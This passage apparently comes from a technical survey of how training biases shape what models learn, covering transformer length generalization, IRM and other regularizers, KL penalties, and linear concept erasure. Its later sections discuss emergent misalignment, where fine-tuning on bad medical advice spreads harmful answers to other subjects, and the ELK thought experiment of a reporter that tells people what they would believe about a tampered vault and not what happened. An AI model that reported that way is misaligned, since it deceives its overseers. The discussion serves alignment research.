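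"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?" conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data. Transformers trained to count from one number to another on sequences of 60 or more tokens were almost perfect at 150. Transformers also generalized to longer inputs when sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying strings without repeated symbols. They did not generalize on addition, copying with repeats or parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even), which have no simple RASP-L program. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs were five tokens longer than in training.

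The same bias can also determine which rule a transformer learns when input length stays the same. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to say whether 20 bits were all 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so the rule "the first 15 bits are all 1" fitted just as well. On test inputs whose only 0 was among the last five bits, the transformer was right every time. Which rule is simpler depends on the architecture, and a transformer can look for a 0 anywhere in the string with a single attention operation but would need extra computation to ignore the last five positions. An earlier theory, which measured a rule's simplicity by the degree of the polynomial that represents it, predicts that the transformer would learn the 15-bit rule instead.

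### Checking brackets by counting

RASP-L is defined too loosely to prove that a task has no program. C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, is more precise. Its main operation counts how many positions so far meet some condition. A program can add, subtract and compare these counts, and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". Transformers can do this because an attention head that weights all positions equally computes the share of them that meet the condition. Comparing two shares of the same string is the same as comparing two counts.

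Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a six-line program that recognizes balanced brackets nested at most four deep:

1. So far, there are at least as many opening brackets as closing ones.
2. So far, opening brackets outnumber closing ones by at most four.
3. Lines 1 and 2 both hold here.
4. Line 3 has held at every position up to here.
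5. The numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.
6. Lines 4 and 5 both hold.

The program accepts a string if line 6 is true at the last position. For `(())`, the surplus of opening brackets runs 1, 2, 1, 0, so the program accepts. For `())(`, it runs 1, 0, −1, 0. The numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, but line 4 fails because the surplus was negative at the third position. Line 4 counts the positions where line 3 fails and requires that count to be zero. Line 3 also depends on counts, so the program has *depth* two, meaning counts within counts. No line refers to the length of the string, so the program is correct for strings of any length.

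### A guarantee in the limit

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learning procedure. For each length $n$, the procedure starts with the transformers that can read up to $n$ tokens and keeps those that match the target on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. From these it picks one that nearly minimizes a regularizer, which grows with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and any position-based attention between distant tokens. If a C-RASP program computes the target, then for all sufficiently large $n$, any transformer picked this way is correct on every input of up to $n$ tokens.

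The proof relies on the regularizer, which never has to exceed some fixed value because one fixed program solves the task at all lengths. Only finitely many different algorithms are possible within that limit. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some string of finite length, and the procedure rejects it once the training strings are that long, so beyond some training length only correct algorithms remain.

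Only experiments can show whether the theorem predicts how real models behave, because ordinary training uses a sample of strings, has no such regularizer and may not find the best fit. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They chose the training settings by performance up to length 100, so the test was somewhat easier than the 50-token training limit suggests. Of 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize), they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the other four. The theory also predicted the results on eight algorithmic tasks.

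Expressibility in C-RASP can separate tasks that look almost the same. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a C-RASP program exists for any given regular language. Length generalization differs sharply between two of its examples, strings built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa* and strings built from *ab* and *aabb*. If *a* is a step up and *b* is a step down, the block *bbaa* goes to −1, −2, −1 and 0, always in that order, and never shares a step with *ab*. A program can therefore count each kind of step and check that the counts stay in order. But *ab* and *aabb* both begin with a step up to 1 and end with a step down to 0. After several *ab* blocks, a program can no longer tell from the same counts whether a second climb to 2 belongs to a new block or to an illegal string such as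 *aababb*.

### What pretraining changes

Large models learn from far more varied text than these small transformers, and this might remove the limits. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested this on copying and retrieval. In the retrieval tasks, the model has to return the token just before or just after a given query token. C-RASP can express these tasks when the query occurs once, or when the model must use its first occurrence, but not when it must use the last. It can express copying only if no token repeats. Direction doesn't affect whether C-RASP can express a copying or retrieval task.

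Direction did matter to pretrained models. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were consistently better at retrieving the token after the query than the one before it, and at copying forwards than backwards. They also copied sequences with repeated tokens almost perfectly at lengths up to 50, which should be hard according to the theory, and did poorly at retrieval by first occurrence, which should be easy. But forward copying began to fail on meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Nearly all the errors started at a token that was followed by different tokens at different points in the text, so finding an earlier occurrence of it was not enough to determine what came next.

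Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The model was perfect on all six tasks that C-RASP can express and less accurate on the four that C-RASP cannot. Fine-tuning largely removed the difference between the forward and backward directions. They traced that difference to *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Disabling these heads ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, which relies on heads that copy what came before the earlier occurrence. Pretraining had strengthened induction heads more than the backward heads, and fine-tuning could strengthen either. Pretraining thus changed which learnable rules were easier for the model, but the tasks that generalized to longer inputs were still the ones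 the theory predicted. This evidence comes from one fairly small model, and a model trained on very long contexts might not run into this limit in ordinary use.

### How long must the training strings be?

Huang and colleagues proved that some training length is enough, but they did not specify that length. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) looked for a computable bound, meaning a way to compute a sufficient length from the size of the target program. For machines with $c$ states, strings of length up to $2c-2$ are enough. They proved that a class of programs has a computable bound exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two programs in the class always give the same answers. Given a bound, one can decide this by running both programs on every string up to that length. Conversely, given such an algorithm, one can list all pairs of programs up to a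 given size that give different answers on some string, find the shortest such string for each pair, and use the length of the longest of these strings as the bound.

Chen and colleagues found bounds for C-RASP programs of depth one and for some of depth two. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues then proved that no computable bound exists for C-RASP as a whole, or even for all programs of depth two. An algorithm that could decide whether any two programs accept the same strings could compare a given program with one that rejects everything, and so decide whether the given program accepts any string at all. They showed that this would also make it possible to decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which Matiyasevich had proved no algorithm can do.

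To connect the two problems, they break the equation into small ones of the forms $x=c$, $x+y=z$ and $x\cdot y=z$. A string represents the value of each variable by the number of times its letter occurs. Checking a constant or a sum then only requires comparing counts. For a product, the program accepts only strings of the form

$$x^n\,(z^n\,y\,Z^n\,Y)^m,$$

where the exponents give the number of repetitions. Such a string has $n$ copies of $x$, $m$ of $y$ and $nm$ of $z$. For $3\times 2=6$, it is *xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY*, without the spaces. The capital letters are there to make the pattern checkable. Besides checking that the letters come in the right order, the program requires that at every $y$ the surplus of $z$ over $Z$ equals the number of $x$'s, and that at every $Y$ the surplus is zero. Finally, it joins the strings for all the small equations with separators and requires each variable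 to have the same count throughout. It accepts some string exactly when the original equation has a solution.

The training length that guarantees success for every program of a given size therefore grows faster than any computable function of that size. A sufficient length exists for each size, because there are only finitely many such programs, but no general method can find it. This holds even if the learner sees every string up to the chosen length and fits them all perfectly. A developer can thus prove that a transformer trained by the idealized procedure will eventually extrapolate correctly without being able to compute whether the current training strings are long enough. Particular tasks can have short, known bounds, but the developer has to establish these separately.

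### Bounds for fixed precision

The negative result applies to transformers that do not round numbers inside attention, which lets them spread attention evenly over any number of positions. Real hardware rounds everywhere, and a transformer with fixed precision throughout can count only up to a threshold. For such models, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues found a computable bound on the training length needed, which is exponential in the model's size. They also proved that this bound cannot be much improved in the worst case. With $p$ bits of precision, a one-layer transformer can accept exactly the strings that contain at least $2^p$ copies of *a*. Distinguishing it from a model that rejects everything requires a training string of at least $2^p$ tokens, which is 65,536 when $p=16$.

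The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so an exponential length allows a doubly exponential number of examples. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed one of these exponentials by describing strings in compressed form, with a thousand *a*'s written as the letter and the number. If two fixed-precision programs disagree on any string, they disagree on one whose compressed description has a length at most polynomial in the size of the programs. Training on strings with descriptions this short is therefore enough, and there are only exponentially many of them.

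This also helps to explain a result that seemed to contradict the theory. C-RASP cannot express parity in general, but it can express parity for strings with at most $2k$ copies of *a*, by listing the allowed counts 0, 2, 4 and so on. Transformers fail to generalize on this restricted task even for moderate $k$, such as 50. The program's size grows in proportion to $k$ because of the list, so the bound on the number of examples is exponential in $k$. A program that checks for more than $k$ copies grows only with $\log k$, so its bound is polynomial in $k$, and transformers generalize well on that task. Both bounds are upper bounds, so they are consistent with the failure on parity but do not prove that it must happen.

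Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, worked out how the number of training strings needed depends on their length. In their analysis, no number of strings shorter than a threshold $C$ guarantees that the model will handle longer inputs. With an alphabet of $s$ letters, strings of length exactly $C$ can require on the order of $s^C$ examples, because very few random strings that short show the behaviour that matters. Lengthening them to $sC$ reduces the requirement by a factor of at least $s^C/2$. With two letters and $C=10$, going from 10 to 20 tokens means at least 512 times fewer examples. Transformers trained in the ordinary way showed the same pattern on three families of tasks, so for a fixed number of training tokens, fewer, longer strings often work better. But the constants in the formulas are too large to give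 realistic numbers for an actual model.

### Tasks outside the class

When no C-RASP program computes the target, the idealized procedure can still fit every training length, but only with transformers whose layers, heads, precision or weights keep growing, so they never converge on one algorithm. One such target is copying an arbitrary string, where a model needs every symbol of the first half to write the second half. Huang and colleagues proved that in the transformers their guarantee covers, the information passed from the first half to the second fits in a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the string's length, which is enough for a few counts but not for an arbitrary string.

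In terms of prior odds, such a task is an unusual rule for a transformer, and more short examples will not change that. Changing the format can make it less unusual, because it changes the function the model must compute at each step. One way is to use a *scratchpad*, also called a chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate results before its answer. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives a scratchpad for parity that only requires counting. For the input 1101, the model writes E, O, E, O (for "even" and "odd"), alternating until it has written one more letter than there are 1s. The last letter is the answer.

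Zhou and colleagues had earlier used a different scratchpad for parity that labelled the positions in the input and kept a running answer. Every run trained on strings of up to 40 bits was perfectly accurate at 50 bits. For addition, they labelled the digits and had the model write the answer from the last digit to the first, so that each carry depended on the digit it had just written. Most runs trained on more than 40 digits were then perfectly accurate at 50 digits, even on sums with the longest possible chain of carries. When the model wrote the answer in the usual order, the labels helped with random sums, but they helped with chains of carries longer than any in training only once the training data included more long chains. A scratchpad that seemed natural for finding the most frequent symbol lowered accuracy, because writing it took a longer program than finding the answer directly.

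A developer can also change the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes models that run the same layers repeatedly, with more passes for harder problems. It reports that these models generalize to longer inputs better than the baselines do.

In principle, a transformer with a scratchpad can carry out any computation. But Kraus and colleagues proved that with a fixed set of symbols, C-RASP scratchpads can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Researchers believe that evaluating a nested logical formula lies outside that class. The obstacles are copying and finding the last occurrence of something, such as a variable's latest value. Kraus and colleagues get around the first with *signposts*, unique tokens that label each location. For the second, the model writes down only changes of value and finds the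 latest value by counting them. For example, a variable that starts at 0 is now 1 if the record contains one more change from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0.

They proved that, with both devices, length generalization is possible for any computation under a similar idealized learning procedure. Both devices also improved length generalization in transformers trained from scratch, and similar formats helped when prompting pretrained models. The proof requires more signposts for larger problems, but a real model has a fixed vocabulary, so the developer has to include enough signposts for the longest input the model will receive.

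## Can a penalty in the training objective select the intended rule?

In Huang and colleagues' theorem about longer inputs, the learner uses a regularizer to choose among transformers that all fit the short training strings. Developers can add regularizers to ordinary training for the same purpose. A penalty raises the training loss for some rules but doesn't make them impossible, as an architecture can, so enough data can still override it.

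The most common regularizer is *weight decay*, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a model uses two numbers to predict whether an object earns a reward: a shape feature $s$, which is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and a colour feature $c$, which is 3 for red and −3 for blue. Its prediction is $w_s s+w_c c$, and the training targets are 1 for red squares and −1 for blue circles. Every pair of weights with $w_s+3w_c=1$ fits the data perfectly. Of these pairs, $w_s=0.1$ and $w_c=0.3$ has the smallest sum of squares, so a small weight decay penalty favours it. The model then outputs 0.8 for a red circle, close to the 1 it outputs for a red square.

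Weight decay favours colour only because the colour input has larger values, so a smaller weight produces the same output. If shape were ±3 and colour ±1, it would favour shape. A developer who intends the shape rule can penalize $w_c^2$ 100 times as heavily as $w_s^2$. The shape weight is then about 0.92 and the colour weight about 0.03, and the output for a red circle is about −0.83. Uniform weight decay selects a rule regardless of which one the developer intends. Unequal penalties can reflect that intention, but the developer has to know which weights handle colour, and a deep network may have no separate set of weights that does.

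*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme case. One variable causes the outcome and predicts it with a coefficient of a million, while another is an effect of the outcome and predicts it with a coefficient of about a millionth. When there are fewer examples than input variables, either variable can fit the data, and a preference for small weights selects the effect. But the effect's coefficient differs tenfold between the two sources of data, while the cause's stays the same. The paper's method, also called Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), uses such differences to select the features a model should rely on.

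### Invariant Risk Minimization

IRM needs training data from several *environments*, meaning datasets collected under different conditions. For example, 80% of the cows might stand on grass in photographs from one country, and 90% in photographs from another. Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), pools all the photographs and minimizes the average error. The resulting model may label green pictures as cows. The link between cows and grass varies between the two countries, but the link between cows and their shape stays the same.

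The method looks for a representation $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible one in every environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. Causes of the label meet this condition because their relation to it stays the same when something else in the system changes. Moving the camera to a beach changes the background but not what makes an animal a cow.

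This constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version, IRMv1, turns it into a penalty:

$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a number that multiplies its output. The gradient is zero in an environment if scaling the output slightly up or down would not reduce the error there.

A small example from the same paper shows how the penalty can pick out a cause. Let $X_1$ have variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. In one environment $\sigma^2=10$ and in the other $\sigma^2=20$. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both variables puts a weight of 0.91 on $X_2$ in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. For a predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ with squared error, the gradient is zero when

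$$\sigma^2\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2=0.$$

This can hold for both values of $\sigma^2$ only if the bracket is zero, which makes $b=0$ and leaves $a=0$ or $a=1$. With $a=0$ the model always predicts zero, and its large error rules it out. The remaining solution is $Y=X_1$, the causal rule. Its mean squared errors are 10 and 20, while using both variables brings the error below 1 in each environment. The penalty therefore has to outweigh a large gain in training accuracy.

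The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, in which a model must tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape can predict its label at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
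|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM removed most of the model's reliance on colour without any statement that colour was the problem. But the researchers had divided the data into two environments that differed only in how well colour predicted the label, which gave the learner a good deal of information about the problem.

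### How many environments does it take?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features keep a fixed relation to the label and $d_e$ others do not. If the inputs are a linear function of these features, the best solution to the IRM problem is the intended one only when there are more than $d_e$ environments.

Suppose two features vary, greenness and brightness, on scales where the average for camels is always the negative of the average for cows and the spread is always the same. Cows average 2 for greenness and 1 for brightness in one environment, and 1 and 2 in the other. The sum of the two features averages 3 for cows in both environments, so a classifier based on the sum performs equally well in both and meets the IRM condition. In a country where cows average −2 and −1, it would misclassify most animals.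 Colored MNIST has two environments and one varying feature, so it is on the favourable side of the threshold. Ordinary photographs probably have far more varying features than there are environments available for training.

When the inputs are a nonlinear function of the features, even having many training environments doesn't guarantee that the penalty selects the intended rule. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training data and all the features everywhere else. Its penalty is nearly zero because almost all the training data lie in the region where it uses only the stable features. With 1,000 varying features and one choice of the region's size, fewer than one training input in $10^{13}$ falls outside that region. In an environment far enough from those in training, the predictor behaves like an ordinary ERM model on almost every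 input. If the varying features' correlation with the label also reverses strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong nearly all the time.

The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists, not that gradient descent would find it. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that IRMv1 also failed in trained networks on variants of Colored MNIST, most clearly when colour rather than the digit was the stable feature.

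### Benchmarks and re-evaluations

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped develop IRM, soon tested it against ordinary training (ERM) on a larger scale. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets, each drawn from several environments. They trained 45,900 networks to compare carefully tuned ERM with eight other methods, always testing on an environment left out of training. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. When they chose settings using held-out data from the training environments, IRM averaged 66.0% and ERM 67.0%.

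On Colored MNIST, that way of choosing settings gave IRM 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. IRM was clearly ahead, at 70.2% against 58.5%, only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings with data from the test environment. Choosing the weight $\lambda$ by accuracy in the training environments tends to undo the penalty, because in most of them a model that uses colour scores higher than one that ignores it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings.

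Those studies are at least five years old, but IRM has done no better in later tests on the same kind of benchmark. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists averages over four image datasets of 59.8% for ERM and 52.2% for IRM with the same kind of network. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) found no consistent improvement from IRM on three datasets, and near-identical accuracy (95.2% against 95.1%) when the whole network was fine-tuned on one of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with showing that most of the gains in earlier papers came from inconsistent evaluation. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) also cites a theoretical result that, under common assumptions, no method can fundamentally improve on ERM's worst-case error.

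IRM did much better in a recent study of text classification. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) added shortcuts to three datasets in three ways, making nine combinations. They inserted words that depended on the label, added a hidden common cause, or selected examples unevenly. The inserted words matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never at test. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training set. Only the last layer, which was linear, was trainable, so the setting was close to the one where theory is most favourable to IRM.

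The main difference from DomainBed is that Grunenwald and colleagues built environments that differ in the strength of a known shortcut, while DomainBed's photographs, cartoons and sketches differ in many ways at once. They also describe an earlier study of language inference in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text and more when researchers built them around a known bias. So most of the information about the intended rule seems to come from whoever divides up the data. Even when the data is divided around a known shortcut, the benefit may be small. On a variant of Colored MNIST in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), IRM scored 72% and ERM 69% with 500 training examples, and 91% and 90% with 2,000.

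*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls IRM "one bias among many" in large networks. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, still defends the underlying idea, arguing that a statement's truth should be judged by whether it holds across changes of environment, not by how probable it is under one distribution. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to training on human preferences, treating different wordings of the same request as the environments. The reward signal is more reliable for some wordings than for others, which complicates this approach.

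Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* that even a perfectly invariant model may not be the most accurate one, because the unstable features it leaves out may carry extra information about the label in every environment. Their method for outlining organs in medical scans keeps both kinds of feature and hides some at random during training. A model that ignored the stable features would do badly whenever the unstable ones were hidden, so the model has to make some use of the stable features but can still use the unstable ones.

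### Penalties on input gradients

If a developer already knows which parts of an input are irrelevant, there is no need to infer them from environments. In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a penalty for this in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A person marks the irrelevant parts of each training example, setting $A_{nd}=1$ if input $d$ of example $n$ should not matter and 0 otherwise. The training objective then includes

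$$\lambda\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_{nk}\Big)^2,$$

where $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$. The derivative measures how much a small change in that input would alter the prediction, so the penalty is zero when small changes to the marked inputs have no effect.

One experiment used tiny coloured images that two rules classified equally well, one about the four corner pixels and the other about three pixels at the top. Ordinary training produced a network that used the corners, but penalizing gradients at the corners produced one that used the top pixels. The labels were the same both times, so the penalty alone determined which rule the network learned.

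The penalty controls only the slope at the training points. Suppose every training object has a colour value of exactly 0 or 1, and a network's output depends on colour $c$ through

$$z(c)=40\max(0,c-0.4)-40\max(0,c-0.6)-4.$$

This function is −4 for every $c$ below 0.4 and 4 for every $c$ above 0.6. Its slope is zero at 0 and at 1, so the penalty is zero. But changing an object from one colour to the other reverses the prediction. A penalty that compares the outputs for an object and a recoloured copy would detect the reversal.

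Marking inputs also works only when the unwanted feature has a location. A hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray is easy to mark, but an object's colour is hard to mark because it occupies the same pixels as the object's shape. Some later methods use heat maps showing what influenced a prediction. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), for instance, bases its regularizer on contrasting pairs of visual explanations. When a language model gives harmful advice on many subjects after training on one, there may be no words to mark.

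### Keeping a fine-tuned language model close to the original

With language models, developers can penalize changes in behaviour instead. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the fine-tuned model gives a response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ and the original gave it with probability $\pi_0(y\mid x)$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

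The penalty is zero when the fine-tuned model and the original model respond identically to a prompt, and positive otherwise. To keep fine-tuning narrow, a developer averages the penalty over prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning task and adds $\lambda$ times the average to the training loss. The original model's responses serve as the target, so nobody has to write correct answers for these prompts.

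Weight decay can favor a broad rule over a narrow one, which helps explain why a penalty that selects the narrow rule might be necessary to avoid emergent misalignment. Suppose the log-odds that a model gives a harmful answer start at −6, and fine-tuning on bad medical advice has to raise them to 4. The model can add an amount $b$ on every prompt and a further amount $m$ on medical prompts only. Every training prompt is medical, so any $b$ and $m$ that sum to 10 fit equally well. Weight decay favors the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is $b=m=5$. The narrow rule, $b=0$ and $m=10$, has twice the sum of squares. With $b=5$, the log-odds on other subjects rise to −1, and the probability of a harmful answer goes from 0.2% to 27%.

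A KL penalty on non-medical prompts reverses the preference. The divergence is about 1.03 nats per prompt under the even split and zero under the narrow rule. With a large enough $\lambda$, training therefore moves towards the narrow rule despite its larger weights. In this example, the penalty does not hurt performance on medical prompts because the model can already tell them apart from the rest. If it had to learn that distinction, a strong penalty could prevent it from learning the medical answers.

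This calculation has only two weights, while a real model has billions. There is some evidence that the broad behaviour takes very little change to the model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it in a model with 14 billion parameters by training only rank-1 adapters on nine of its layers. A rank-1 adapter adds the product of one column of numbers and one row to a weight matrix, which is the simplest change to the whole matrix. The experiment does not show that the narrow behaviour needs a larger change. Changing the learning schedule does not seem to be enough to produce the narrow behaviour, since none of the 29 schedules Zhang and colleagues tried did so without raising the training loss.

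Mixing harmless examples into the fine-tuning data is another way to signal that the model's behavior on other subjects should not change. Researchers disagree about whether this prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to how models are tested, because longer test prompts substantially change how misaligned the same kind of model appears.

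A KL penalty has a similar weakness, because it covers only the kinds of prompt in its sample. A penalty averaged over ordinary conversations would barely reflect misalignment that appears mainly when the model is asked to answer with a Python string, as it did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. The most useful prompts for the penalty probably resemble the fine-tuning data in everything except the property meant to trigger the new behaviour, so choosing them requires knowing that property.

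### A reporter that tells people what they would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical case in which no one can supply the deciding examples. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers therefore train a second part of the system, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

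People can train the reporter only on situations simple enough for them to know the answer. At least two reporters fit that data perfectly. The *direct translator* reports, in human terms, what the predictor has worked out. The *human simulator* reports what a person who saw the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and nobody can label those cases reliably. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces those mistakes.

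Christiano and colleagues consider several regularizers that might favour the translator, including a penalty on computation time. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator might only have to look it up, while the simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning from the video. But the penalty could select the simulator instead if the predictor describes the world very differently from people. For example, the predictor might store what is at each point in space, so that the translator has to search those points for the diamond. A vault ten metres on each side contains a billion points spaced a centimetre apart. Simulating a person who watches the video and sees a diamond on a pedestal could take less computation than that search. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists severe mismatches between the predictor's description and a person's among the conditions that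 make the problem especially hard.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a regularizer that rewards variable answers. If a thousand different plans would all show a person the same intact diamond, the simulator answers "yes" every time, while the translator's answer depends on what really happened. The developer could therefore reward a reporter for answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

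The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. It estimates how likely a person who had seen the video would consider each possible situation, picks one at random with those probabilities, and answers as if it were true. If the camera does not show the corridor and a person would give even odds that someone is standing there, the reporter says "yes" half the time. Its answers change with the predictor's state but carry no information about the corridor. If people's odds are well calibrated, its answers are exactly as variable as the truth. In the training situations, people are nearly certain, so the reporter picks the right answer almost every time.

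Later work has not removed the difficulty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask how to make a system honest about variables hidden from the person it talks to, and they give a negative answer in their title. Either penalty could still work for a particular predictor, for example one that describes the world enough like people do that translation is easy. The counterexamples show that a developer cannot count on this without knowing how the predictor works.

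### What a low penalty establishes

A low weight penalty is a property of the model itself, so it holds for every input. In the first example, the weights 0.1 and 0.3 guarantee that moving an input by a distance $d$ changes the output by at most about $0.32d$, however far the input is from the training data. But this only limits how steep the function is, and the weights 0.3 and 0.1 would give the same limit.

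The IRM, input-gradient and KL penalties are averages over particular inputs, so they can miss rare cases even among inputs from the same source. If 1% of prompts trigger a new behaviour, a random sample of 300 prompts has about a 5% chance of including none of them. Training will also reduce a penalty in whatever way is easiest, which may be to change the model only on the inputs the developer measures.

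A developer can partly correct for this by computing the same quantity on environments or prompts not used in training. In the vault example, a developer can measure a reporter's computation time or the variability of its answers on any plan, including plans that would fool a person, but cannot check whether the answers are true.

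## Can an unwanted concept be kept out of what a model learns?

An object's colour is hard to mark separately from its shape in an image, but the two may be easier to separate inside the network. A concept often corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's representation space. Adding the concept to an input then shifts the input's representation in that direction, whatever else the input contains. A developer who knows the direction can remove it from the representations during training, or add it to them, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn the concept itself.

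### Deleting a direction

Suppose one layer of a network represents each object as a vector of two numbers. Red adds (4, 3) and blue subtracts it, while a square adds (0, 5) and a circle subtracts it. The colour direction, scaled to length 1, is $u=(0.8,0.6)$. To delete the colour direction from an object's vector $h$, the developer computes $h-(u\cdot h)\,u$. For a red square, $h=(4,8)$ and $u\cdot h=3.2+4.8=8$, so the result is $(4,8)-(6.4,4.8)=(-2.4,3.2)$.

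| Object | Original vector | Amount along $u$ | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (4, 8) | 8 | (−2.4, 3.2) |
| Blue square | (−4, 2) | −2 | (−2.4, 3.2) |
| Red circle | (4, −2) | 2 | (2.4, −3.2) |
| Blue circle | (−4, −8) | −8 | (2.4, −3.2) |

Red and blue squares now have the same vector, so no later layer can treat them differently. If the developer trains a linear output only on red squares and blue circles, with targets 1 and −1, the smallest weights that fit are (−0.15, 0.2). These weights also give 1 for blue squares and −1 for red circles. The training examples haven't changed, but the model can no longer learn to give 1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones.

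To find the colour direction, the developer needs some red circles and blue squares as well as the training objects, but doesn't need their rewards. The training objects are all red squares or blue circles, so subtracting the average blue circle from the average red square gives (8, 16), which mixes colour with shape. Deleting that direction would turn both kinds of training object into (0, 0) and leave nothing to learn from. Comparing red and blue objects of both shapes gives the colour direction, (8, 6).

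### What linear erasure proves

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a deletion of this kind is complete, meaning that no linear reader can predict the concept better than a constant guess, if and only if the groups with and without the concept have the same average vector. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear reader's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average vector, so groups with the same average vector also have the same average output. With any convex loss, replacing each member's output with its group's average cannot raise the expected loss. Since that average is the same for both groups, a constant guess does at least as well as the reader.

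Many deletions make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector, $W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ projects onto the direction in which the rescaled groups differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. In the example, the simple deletion moves the four vectors by 8, 2, 2 and 8, a mean squared change of 34. LEACE moves each by 5, a mean squared change of 25. It leaves squares at (0, 5) and circles at (0, −5), so the distance between them due to shape is unchanged.

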